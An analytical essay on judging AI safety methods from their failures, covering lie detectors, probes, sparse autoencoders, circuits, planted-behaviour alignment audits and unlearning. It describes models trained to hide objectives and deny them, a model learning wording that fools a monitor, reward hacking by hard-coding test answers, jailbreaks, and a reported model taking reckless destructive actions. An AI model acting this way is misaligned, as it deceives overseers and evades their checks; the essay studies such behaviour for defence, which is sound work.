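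Her objection applies to the third and fourth columns of the detector table, where the ranking depends heavily on what the auditor assumed. It is weaker after the rewording test, which is the kind of direct test she asks for. An auditor who started with a 5% probability that the rationale was false, instead of 20%, would still end at 71%. The remaining weakness is the assumption that a true rationale would rarely produce the same test result.

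A defender could challenge that assumption by proposing a new auxiliary hypothesis, for example that rewording a statement changed whether the model believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* considers a hypothesis that does badly with the best-supported auxiliaries but much better with an alternative set. How much the alternative helps is limited by how probable it is. If there is a 2% chance that rewording changed the model's belief, this possibility can add at most 0.02 to the probability of the test result if the rationale is true. The defender could strengthen the reply by finding independent evidence that the belief changed.

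### Nearly sound methods

Soundness is all or nothing by definition, but a false rationale can be nearly true. For example, a detector might identify falsehoods correctly except in one unusual kind of sentence that auditors will rarely encounter. A failure on such a sentence would refute the rationale but give little reason to stop using the detector.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) allows for this in paired protection systems. The paper calls a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on a demand is at most a small number ε. The assessor chooses ε so that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 in all. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through all 100 without a failure is about 99%.

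Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B, as in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, and let q be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The bound on the probability that both channels fail on a demand becomes

ε × (1 − q) + P(A fails) × q.

If ε is zero, this reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a channel that may be perfect.

Quasi-perfection is also easier to support by testing. A long run of successes cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one with a minute failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues had found that a very cautious assessor's confidence in perfection might never rise. In one example, they set ε at 1 in a million and the prior probability of perfection at about 22%. The upper bound on the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect is still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure, but falls to 0.014% after 10 million. This result still requires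 some prior probability of outright perfection.

The argument can therefore rest on the weaker premise that good methods fail far less often than bad ones, rather than on soundness being all or nothing. A single failure is close to decisive only when the two failure rates are far apart. If a quasi-perfect channel fails at most once in 10,000 demands and the alternative fails once in 100, one failure favours the alternative by at least 100 to 1. If the alternative fails once in 5,000, one failure may favour it by only 2 to 1.

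A failure rate depends on the mix of cases. Zhao and colleagues assume that demands arrive independently from a fixed distribution. That assumption may not hold for a deceptive model, which, unlike a reactor, might come to produce more of the cases its safety system handles badly. It might make more statements that a detector misreads, either through its own planning or because training rewarded it for avoiding detection. A detector that is quasi-perfect on ordinary statements could then fail often, so a diagnosed weakness in an AI safety method matters more than its frequency in testing would suggest.

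### Narrowing the claim

After a failure, developers can replace the original rationale with a narrower one. This is legitimate if the diagnosis explains where the new limits fall and the narrower claim makes predictions that could fail. Suppose a lie detector works in English but misses lies in Welsh, and the developers find that the model understands Welsh poorly. The original rationale required the model to represent a statement as false, which it can hardly do with a sentence it doesn't understand. The developers could restrict the claim to languages the model handles well, and predict that the detector will work in French but fail in other languages the model handles poorly.

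For the wording detector, a similar restriction would cover only statements whose style reveals whether they are honest. The detector may well be accurate on these, but its accuracy would rest on style, not on the original rationale that it detects a representation of falsehood. Auditors who needed to detect well-disguised lies would have no reason to use it.

Narrowing a claim also raises its probability. Dorling notes that a scientist might have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how much the theory is taken to cover. Narrowing merely shields a claim from the evidence if the developers draw the boundary around the known failure without an independent reason, or if they quote the narrow claim's higher probability while still relying on the broad one.

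### When doubt spreads to other methods

The cause of a failure can be peculiar to one case, like a corrupted file, or it can affect other verdicts from the same method, like a dependence on wording, or even extend to other methods. Safety engineers call anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case a "defeater". For example, unexpected turbulence higher up may invalidate the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and presents 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. One criterion is to identify the component that the defeater affects, because otherwise people may ignore the failure or generalize it too far. Gohar and colleagues have tried their template on only two case studies, but this criterion is sensible for safety methods too, where the affected component may be one premise of a method's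 rationale.

Suppose there are two lie detectors, A and B. The rationales for both include the premise that the model represents its own false statements as false, which has a probability of 0.8. Each rationale also has a separate premise, with a probability of 0.75, that its detector picks up this representation and nothing else. If the three premises are independent, each detector has a 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 probability of being sound.

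Now suppose an auditor learns that A is unsound, but not why. The prior probability of this was 0.40, of which 0.20 (0.8 × 0.25) comes from cases where the shared premise is true and A's own premise is false. The probability that the shared premise is true therefore falls to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, and the probability that B is sound falls to 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375.

| What the auditor learns about A | Shared premise | B is sound |
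|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A is unsound for an unknown reason | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| A's own premise is false | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The shared premise is false | 0 | 0 |

So a diagnosis of one method's failure can show which other methods to doubt and which not to. If the developers show that A had learned to follow wording, this gives no reason to doubt B unless B's training data had the same flaw. In a real case, the failures of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested apparently came from pairings in the training data. This was a reason to distrust other probes trained on data with the same pairings, but not all probes.

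Zhao and colleagues describe the same kind of dependence between two protection channels, A and B. If A fails, an assessor may suspect that the engineering problem was harder than it looked and become less confident in B, even though B's program has not changed. An auditor might likewise conclude from A's failure that lying is hard to detect in general.

One method's failure can therefore be some reason to doubt others with the same name, if the name stands for a shared way of producing them. An auditor who knows nothing about what proportion of a laboratory's detectors are sound could apply the rule of succession to detectors instead of verdicts. Finding that the first is unsound would lower the probability that the next is sound from 1/2 to 1/3. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, discuss more elaborate models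 of this kind, which treat the failure rates of similar systems as draws from one unknown distribution. They warn that showing software systems are similar enough is often hard, since even control systems of the same type may differ significantly between industries.

### What a repaired method inherits

Developers might repair the wording detector by retraining it on statements in which wording and honesty vary independently. The rationale for the detector then includes a new claim, that retraining removed its dependence on wording. Success on the old 50 cases would not support this claim, because wording and honesty go together in those cases. Success on the 51st would add little support, since the developers designed the repair with that case in mind.

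The parts of the rationale that the diagnosis did not call into question are as well supported as before. In the two-detector calculation, the repaired version of A is in the same position as B, because it shares the premise that the model represents falsehood and has a new premise of its own. But a patch that only adds an exception for the phrase that caused the error leaves the false rationale in place.

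A hit rate doesn't carry over automatically either. Littlewood and colleagues ask what an old system's record implies about a replacement that does the same job in the same environment. They let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure, p_B, is no higher than the old system's, p_A. If p_A is known, the worst case consistent with this belief is

expected p_B ≤ 1 − c × (1 − p_A).

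If the old system failed once in 1,000 demands and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.10, about a hundred times the old failure rate. The bound is this high because the worst case assumes that a replacement worse than the old system fails every time.

A few tests remove most of this pessimism. Suppose the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 demands. After the new system passes 10 tests, the bound on its expected failure probability is about 0.005, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. Further tests can't bring the bound below 0.001, because the assessor has not ruled out that the old system was exactly that reliable and the new one is no better. An assessor who also gives the old system a 50% chance of having been perfect can reach a bound of 0.000037 after 10,000 tests. Developers who repair a method after a well-understood failure can't make that assumption, because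 they know the old version was not perfect.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new system can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,000. The new system keeps the good rate if the old one had it, and improves the bad rate to 1 in 100. After 100 successful tests, an assessor who uses the old distribution rules out the 50% failure rate almost completely and expects a failure rate of about 0.0001. But the improvement made a bad system harder to detect, because a system that fails once in 100 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. The correct expectation is therefore about 0.0028, or 28 times higher.

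The error is smaller in one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, where the old distribution is a beta curve with a mean failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 successful tests, using this curve as the prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.0000089, compared with 0.0000263 in the worst case.

How much developers gain from the old record depends on their confidence in the repair. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 may be a cautious choice for bug fixes, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. They say they know of no practical case in which anyone has quantified this confidence. For a patched detector, new tests that separate wording from honesty would be better evidence than debating the value of c.

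### When the argument succeeds

The more confident an observer is that the mechanism is sound, the stronger the evidence from a failure has to be to change their mind. To bring the probability of soundness below 5%, the likelihood ratio has to be below 1/19 if the observer started at 50%, below 1/171 if they started at 90%, and below about 1/930 if they started at 98%. A single error is rarely that informative without a diagnosis.

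One well-understood failure is nearly decisive against a method's rationale if four conditions hold. The rationale must be specific enough to make the failure very improbable, and the investigation must be unlikely to blame the rationale if it is true. Bad methods must fail much more often than nearly sound ones, and the cause of the failure must also operate in the cases where people rely on the method. Even when all four conditions hold, the method may still have a good hit rate on familiar cases.

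The wording detector meets the conditions if the developers repeat the rewording test on many statements, since one flipped reading could be a fluke. Most of the evidence against the detector then comes from the investigation rather than the original error. The developers could have run the same test before the detector made any mistakes.

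## Which model fits interpretability evidence

Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a neural network, whereas ordinary testing covers only inputs and outputs. One of their three main kinds of claim is that a probe can detect a property, such as whether a user wants help with something harmful.

Researchers claim that they can name what a model represents by using a sparse autoencoder. They train this second network to reconstruct the model's activations through a hidden layer that is much wider than the activations but has only a few units active at a time. Each unit is called a latent. If a latent is active mainly on text about contracts, researchers label it "contracts", and the labelled latents form a dictionary of the model's concepts.

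The third kind of claim is about circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections inside the model that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. Researchers who describe a circuit are claiming to explain how the model computed its answer.

| Claim | Rationale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects a property | The activations represent the property, and the probe reads that representation | The probe's output on one example with a known label |
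| A dictionary names what the model represents | The activations combine a few concepts at a time, and the autoencoder recovers those concepts | Whether a latent's label predicts where it is active in new text |
| A circuit explains an answer | These components produce the answer in the way described | Whether the explanation predicts the output after researchers alter a component |

It seems natural to apply the hit-rate model to probes, because someone who only wants harmful requests flagged can count a probe's errors. The sound-mechanism model seems to suit circuits, because a description of how a language model reached an answer is either correct or not. Dictionaries are harder to place. Researchers can score their labels, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. A label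 could predict a latent's activity very well even if the model has no such concept.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and in some of them the signal predicted the emotional content by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

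An early example concerned saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained networks and found that some maps still looked plausible, and a map that looks the same after the weights are randomized cannot be showing what the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of those models. To score the results, they sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge which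 of the words marked in other examples had activated it.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. As another control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring procedure can give low scores. The procedure failed to separate trained from random networks, apparently because latents in both could have accurate labels.

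The latents did differ in how closely they were tied to single words. In the trained models, they became less so in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. A random network still turns the same word into much the same activations each time, so an autoencoder may be able to find a latent for that word. The label "active on the word 'river'" may therefore be true of a latent in a random network, so its high score isn't evidence that training produced the latent.

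*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

(1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 copies it is about 0.01. The paper used 100 copies in each of three probing experiments:

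- **Sentiment.** Probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- **Geography.** Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before any layer processes them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

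The control separates information already present in the input from information that the network has computed. BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after random processing. The source of the information matters to someone who claims that BERT has learned grammar and that the probe shows where, while someone who only wants to label parts of speech needs to know only the probe's hit rate.

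### What a random-network result refutes

A defender of interpretability could correctly reply that a random-network result refutes a way of checking explanations, but not every explanation that passed the check. For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an explanation describes something the network learned. The researcher assumes that such explanations get high scores 90% of the time and that others do so only 10% of the time. A high score then raises the probability to 90%. Tests on random networks then show that explanations of things the network did not learn get high scores 80% of the time. The probability after a high score is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

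So the explanation is about as probable as it was before anyone scored it. Other explanations lose whatever support the same score gave them, but they may still be true, and different evidence could restore confidence in them. Heap and colleagues themselves think some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation.

The procedure's own rationale holds up much less well. If the claim was that a high average score shows an autoencoder has recovered learned features, high scores on random networks contradict it, whatever their cause. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might preserve sparse structure already present in text or add some of their own, and leave the question to later work. However, randomized versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference. Researchers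 who want to keep using the score can therefore check whether it distinguishes trained from random networks in the models they are studying.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses the score. It reports an average of 0.866 over 100 neurons for a language model designed to have few neurons active at once, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Chance is 0.5. This is good evidence that the first model's neurons are easier to label. Measuring how much of the difference depends on training would also require the score of an untrained network with the same restriction on active neurons.

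### Circuits with more than one pathway

A circuit can pass a standard test and still be the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a small system. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

To test the claim that the system works through A, a researcher switches off everything else by setting B to 0. The output still equals X, so the claim passes. But the claims that the system works through B and that it uses both pass the same test. Testing more inputs would not distinguish the three explanations, because they predict the same output for every input, as with the ally trials in Jayabahu's game. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help either, since A alone and B alone are equally simple.

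The researcher can separate them by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The real output becomes 1. According to the explanation that uses only B, the output should stay at 0, so this result refutes it. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation that uses only A in the same way.

Interpretability evidence is close to an ideal case for the sound-mechanism model. The researcher can set any component to any value, the system has no noise, and each explanation gives an exact prediction, so almost nothing except a wrong explanation can make a prediction fail.

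When researchers disable one component of a large network, others may compensate, so a component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Some pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

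Someone can accept all of this and still believe that a network runs one particular algorithm. The paper argues only that this belief requires evidence that singles out that algorithm. In the mixture model, the alternatives to a proposed circuit must include other circuits that pass the same tests, not just the hypothesis that the proposed circuit does nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

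Even if nobody can check a dictionary against the model's true concepts, researchers can still test whether it helps with a task that has right answers. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations. They tested how well each method detected harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

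The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used two jailbreaks that were absent from training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count, and these also took new forms in the test set. A probe that had only memorized the style of the training jailbreaks should have done badly.

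The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new test set. Probes that used a single latent from a sparse autoencoder did much worse and did not fit even the training data well. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the data changed. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

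The team had expected the opposite, reasoning that if latents correspond to the model's real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data. The result is evidence against that reasoning but does not show which step is wrong. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts, or it may have found them but "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few. Accidental features may also have their own latents, in which case a sparse probe could rely on them just as easily.

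A commenter on the LessWrong post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* notes that autoencoders could give such poor results even if they faithfully capture the model's own concepts, because those may not be the concepts people want. The rationale for an autoencoder can therefore hold even if it does badly on a practical task, though the commenter acknowledges that this mismatch would make the autoencoder much less useful.

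The linear probe's record is also partly due to the autoencoders. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation, making it a real counterpart of the wording detector. The autoencoders had the worse hit rate but exposed a fault in the probe's data, though the team thinks simpler tools could also have found it.

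Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda describes a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods that researchers can test on objective tasks. In effect, this shift asks for a hit rate where the field had hoped for a mechanism. It is a sensible response to the lack of ground truth, but the tests still need controls, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that such benchmarks also include comparisons with random networks.

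### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a behaviour and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the model had been trained to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward system. Three of four teams found the objective.

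The rule of succession gives a fifth team a 4/6 (0.67) chance of success. But all four teams examined the same model, so the figure applies to other teams auditing that model and is little help in predicting whether teams would find other hidden objectives. A team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to run many more trials. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with documents describing it. They then trained every version, by one of two methods, not to confess to it.

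The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess correct, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
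| None | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Five others did, and they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

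A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. After seeing latents related to regulation and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Two of the automated prompting tools did better still, with 15 successes each.

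An auditor who uses a latent in this way doesn't need it to be sound. The auditor uses the latent to form a suspicion, then tests it against the model's behaviour. If the label is wrong, the auditor loses some time. A hit rate is therefore a reasonable measure of the tool's value, provided it covers the whole investigation, including how the auditor uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to interpret good evidence. One model they tested cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder produced latents about the format of such problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding.

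Each tool's hit rate comes from 896 runs on only 56 models, and runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate is less precise than it would be with 896 independent runs. It also depends on the mix of models the researchers chose to build. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best approximates how hard future models will be to audit, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

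Developers now use interpretability to audit their own models, where nobody has planted a known answer to find. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried investigating the model's behaviour with sparse autoencoders and other methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, the latents in that investigation had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic also estimated which latents had affected the model's output.

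In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This awareness is not visible in the model's behaviour. A latent labelled "wrongdoing" might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the situation resembles text in which people discuss wrongdoing. Counting correct labels on ordinary text would not distinguish these explanations. Altering the latent and checking whether the model's choices change as predicted would be better evidence, although people might still dispute the word "aware".

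### From planted examples to natural ones

The hit-rate model assumes that new cases resemble the scored ones. That assumption is doubtful when researchers train a probe on planted deception and then use it to look for deception that arose on its own.

Smith and colleagues, in their paper on deception detectors, describe how strategic deception might differ from simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and whine when it does not need to go out, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Only the bluff is strategic deception, the kind that would make a capable AI system most dangerous, and the three may have little in common internally.

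It is often unclear whether researchers have planted a strategy of deception or only a misleading habit. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording. To find out, researchers could change what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

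Suppose a probe is right on 98% of planted cases. An auditor gives a 60% probability to the claim that natural deception involves the same internal feature, in which case the probe would be right on 98% of natural cases too. If the claim is false, the probe does no better than chance, or 50%. Its expected accuracy on natural cases is then

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.79.

Testing another thousand planted cases would make the 98% more precise but would not change the 60% assigned to the rationale, which accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty.

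A defender of the hit-rate model could also try to estimate the 60% as a frequency, by counting how often probes trained on one kind of case have worked on another. The record so far is mixed. Google DeepMind's linear probe carried over almost perfectly to new jailbreaks, but most of the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested were much less accurate on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. To use such a count, the auditor has to decide which of these changes is more like the change from planted to natural deception. That decision depends on beliefs about what the probe detects and what natural deception looks like inside a model, so choosing the cases still requires the rationale.

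A few natural cases with reliable labels would be far more informative, but researchers mostly lack them. In the example, one correct classification of a natural case would raise the probability of a shared feature from 60% to 75%, and one error would lower it to 6%. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple deception might generalize to strategic deception, but think a developer would need evidence that it does before pausing a deployment on a probe's reading alone.

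## Which model fits unlearning evidence

Researchers have few reliably labelled cases of natural deception, but after trying to remove knowledge from a model, they can test for that knowledge as often as they like. Unlearning starts from a trained model and a forget set, the examples whose influence a developer wants to remove. The rest of the training data is the retain set. A typical method trains the model further so that it does badly on the forget set but still well on the retain set.

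The developer may want the model to behave as if it had never trained on certain data, for instance because someone has asked a company to delete their records. Or the developer may want the model to lack a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the word for the first goal. They define an unlearned model as one that should be statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Training is partly random, so the comparison is between two distributions of models. A common approximate version allows the probability of any outcome to differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small constant δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one distribution than under the other.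 Yoon and colleagues prefer terms such as "suppression" and "editing" for the other uses, because those require someone to decide what the model should not say. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether it should also forget the relevant chemistry.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but they call the first goal "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the second, which is removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set gives only some examples of it. Suppose a network has learned to recognize shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. A network retrained without them may still recognize those two circles, because the remaining data include plenty of others. That result is correct for untraining, but it does not remove the concept of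 a circle.

Removal means that the model matches one that never trained on the relevant data, whether the data is one person's records or every example of a capability. Suppression means that the model still has the knowledge but does not express it under certain conditions.

### Passed tests and recoveries

The claim that unlearning removed knowledge from a model implies that no test will recover that knowledge more easily than the same test would produce it in a model that never had it. Most evaluations check that the model answers questions about the material incorrectly, but a model that only suppresses the knowledge would also pass.

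In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with image classifiers. A classifier's last layer turns the features computed by earlier layers into a class label. When they applied one unlearning method to the whole network, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 92.9%. When they let the same method change only the last layer, those accuracies were zero and 93.4%. The second network still computed exactly the same features as before unlearning, yet it did slightly better on the standard test than the first.

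Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how strong the evidence from each kind of result is. Suppose a suppressed model reveals the knowledge on 1 in 100 ordinary questions, while a model without the knowledge appears to reveal it on 1 in 1,000, through a lucky guess or a scoring error. A recovery test deliberately tries to bring the knowledge back, for instance with a little further training. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of suppressed models and 5% of models without the knowledge.

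| Result | Probability if removed | Probability if suppressed | Likelihood ratio for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary question, knowledge absent | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.009 |
| 100 ordinary questions, knowledge always absent | 0.905 | 0.366 | 2.47 |
| One recovery test, knowledge absent | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| One recovery test, knowledge returns | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

An observer who starts out 50% confident that the knowledge was removed would be 71% confident after 100 clean answers. One successful recovery would then lower that to 13%. The 100 answers are probably weaker evidence than these figures assume, since similar questions are not independent tests.

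The wording detector's error became strong evidence only after developers had found its cause. A recovery needs less investigation because it directly contradicts the claim that the knowledge was deleted, unless the test itself taught the model that knowledge. The 5% in the table is the probability of that happening, and the result depends heavily on it. If the test would teach the knowledge to 60% of models that never had it, the likelihood ratio for a recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and confidence in removal falls only from 71% to 65%.

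### Relearning in language models

Relearning tests were already producing evidence against unlearning in 2024. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), studies from that year by Lo and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues showed that brief further training could restore supposedly forgotten knowledge, even when the training data was unrelated to it.

Xu and colleagues then studied such reversals systematically. In one set of experiments, they gave the language model Yi-6B 100 successive unlearning requests covering scientific abstracts and computer code. They repeated this with different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. Afterwards they briefly retrained the model on the forget set. The table gives the results for gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on the forget set. The original model's accuracy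 was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined but recovered almost completely. At the highest rate, the damage was permanent and just as bad for the material the model was supposed to keep. The distance the model's internal representations had moved distinguished these outcomes better than accuracy after unlearning, which did not clearly separate them. That distance averaged about 12 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest.

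Xu and colleagues also tried adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and compressing the model's weights. None of these restored models whose performance had collapsed in this way, but relearning did. A tester who tried only the first four methods would have found no failures of unlearning, even though the methods were varied.

However, these recoveries are weaker evidence about the forget set than they look, because the model was retrained on the forget set itself and could have learned the material afresh. In fact, it ended slightly above its original accuracy. Xu and colleagues classify forgetting as reversible if relearning restores the model's original performance, a criterion that doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the data.

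At the middle learning rate, relearning raised accuracy on the retain set from 6.2% to 65.0%, although the relearning data did not include that set. Most of the retain set's knowledge must have survived in the weights while the model was unable to use it. This is indirect evidence that the forget set's knowledge survived too, since it would be surprising if it had vanished from the same weights.

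In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw permanent forgetting that spared the rest of the model. Relearning on even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest with a method that changes only selected weights. In one run, it lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised this only to 31.5%. But that relearning used unrelated data, which is a weaker test than using the forget set, and accuracy on the retain set had dropped by 14 points. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and one failed attempt at recovery doesn't support a much stronger claim.

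### Comparison with models that never saw the data

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, supply the missing comparison for image classifiers. They trained ten networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class. They compared these with networks that had learned all ten classes and then unlearned one, using seven unlearning methods. Several methods looked successful. SSD, for example, lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 98.7% to zero and kept accuracy on the others at 97.4%.

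The comparison used six measures of the networks' internal representations. The variation among the ten retrained networks set a normal range for each measure. Of the 42 results for the seven methods, 40 were outside the range and two were inconclusive. Another retrained network, included as a check, was inside the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence against equivalence to retraining, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof that the network has forgotten.

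A network can differ from a retrained one without still having the knowledge, so Yong and colleagues also ran a relearning test. They gave the networks five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90%.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
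| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

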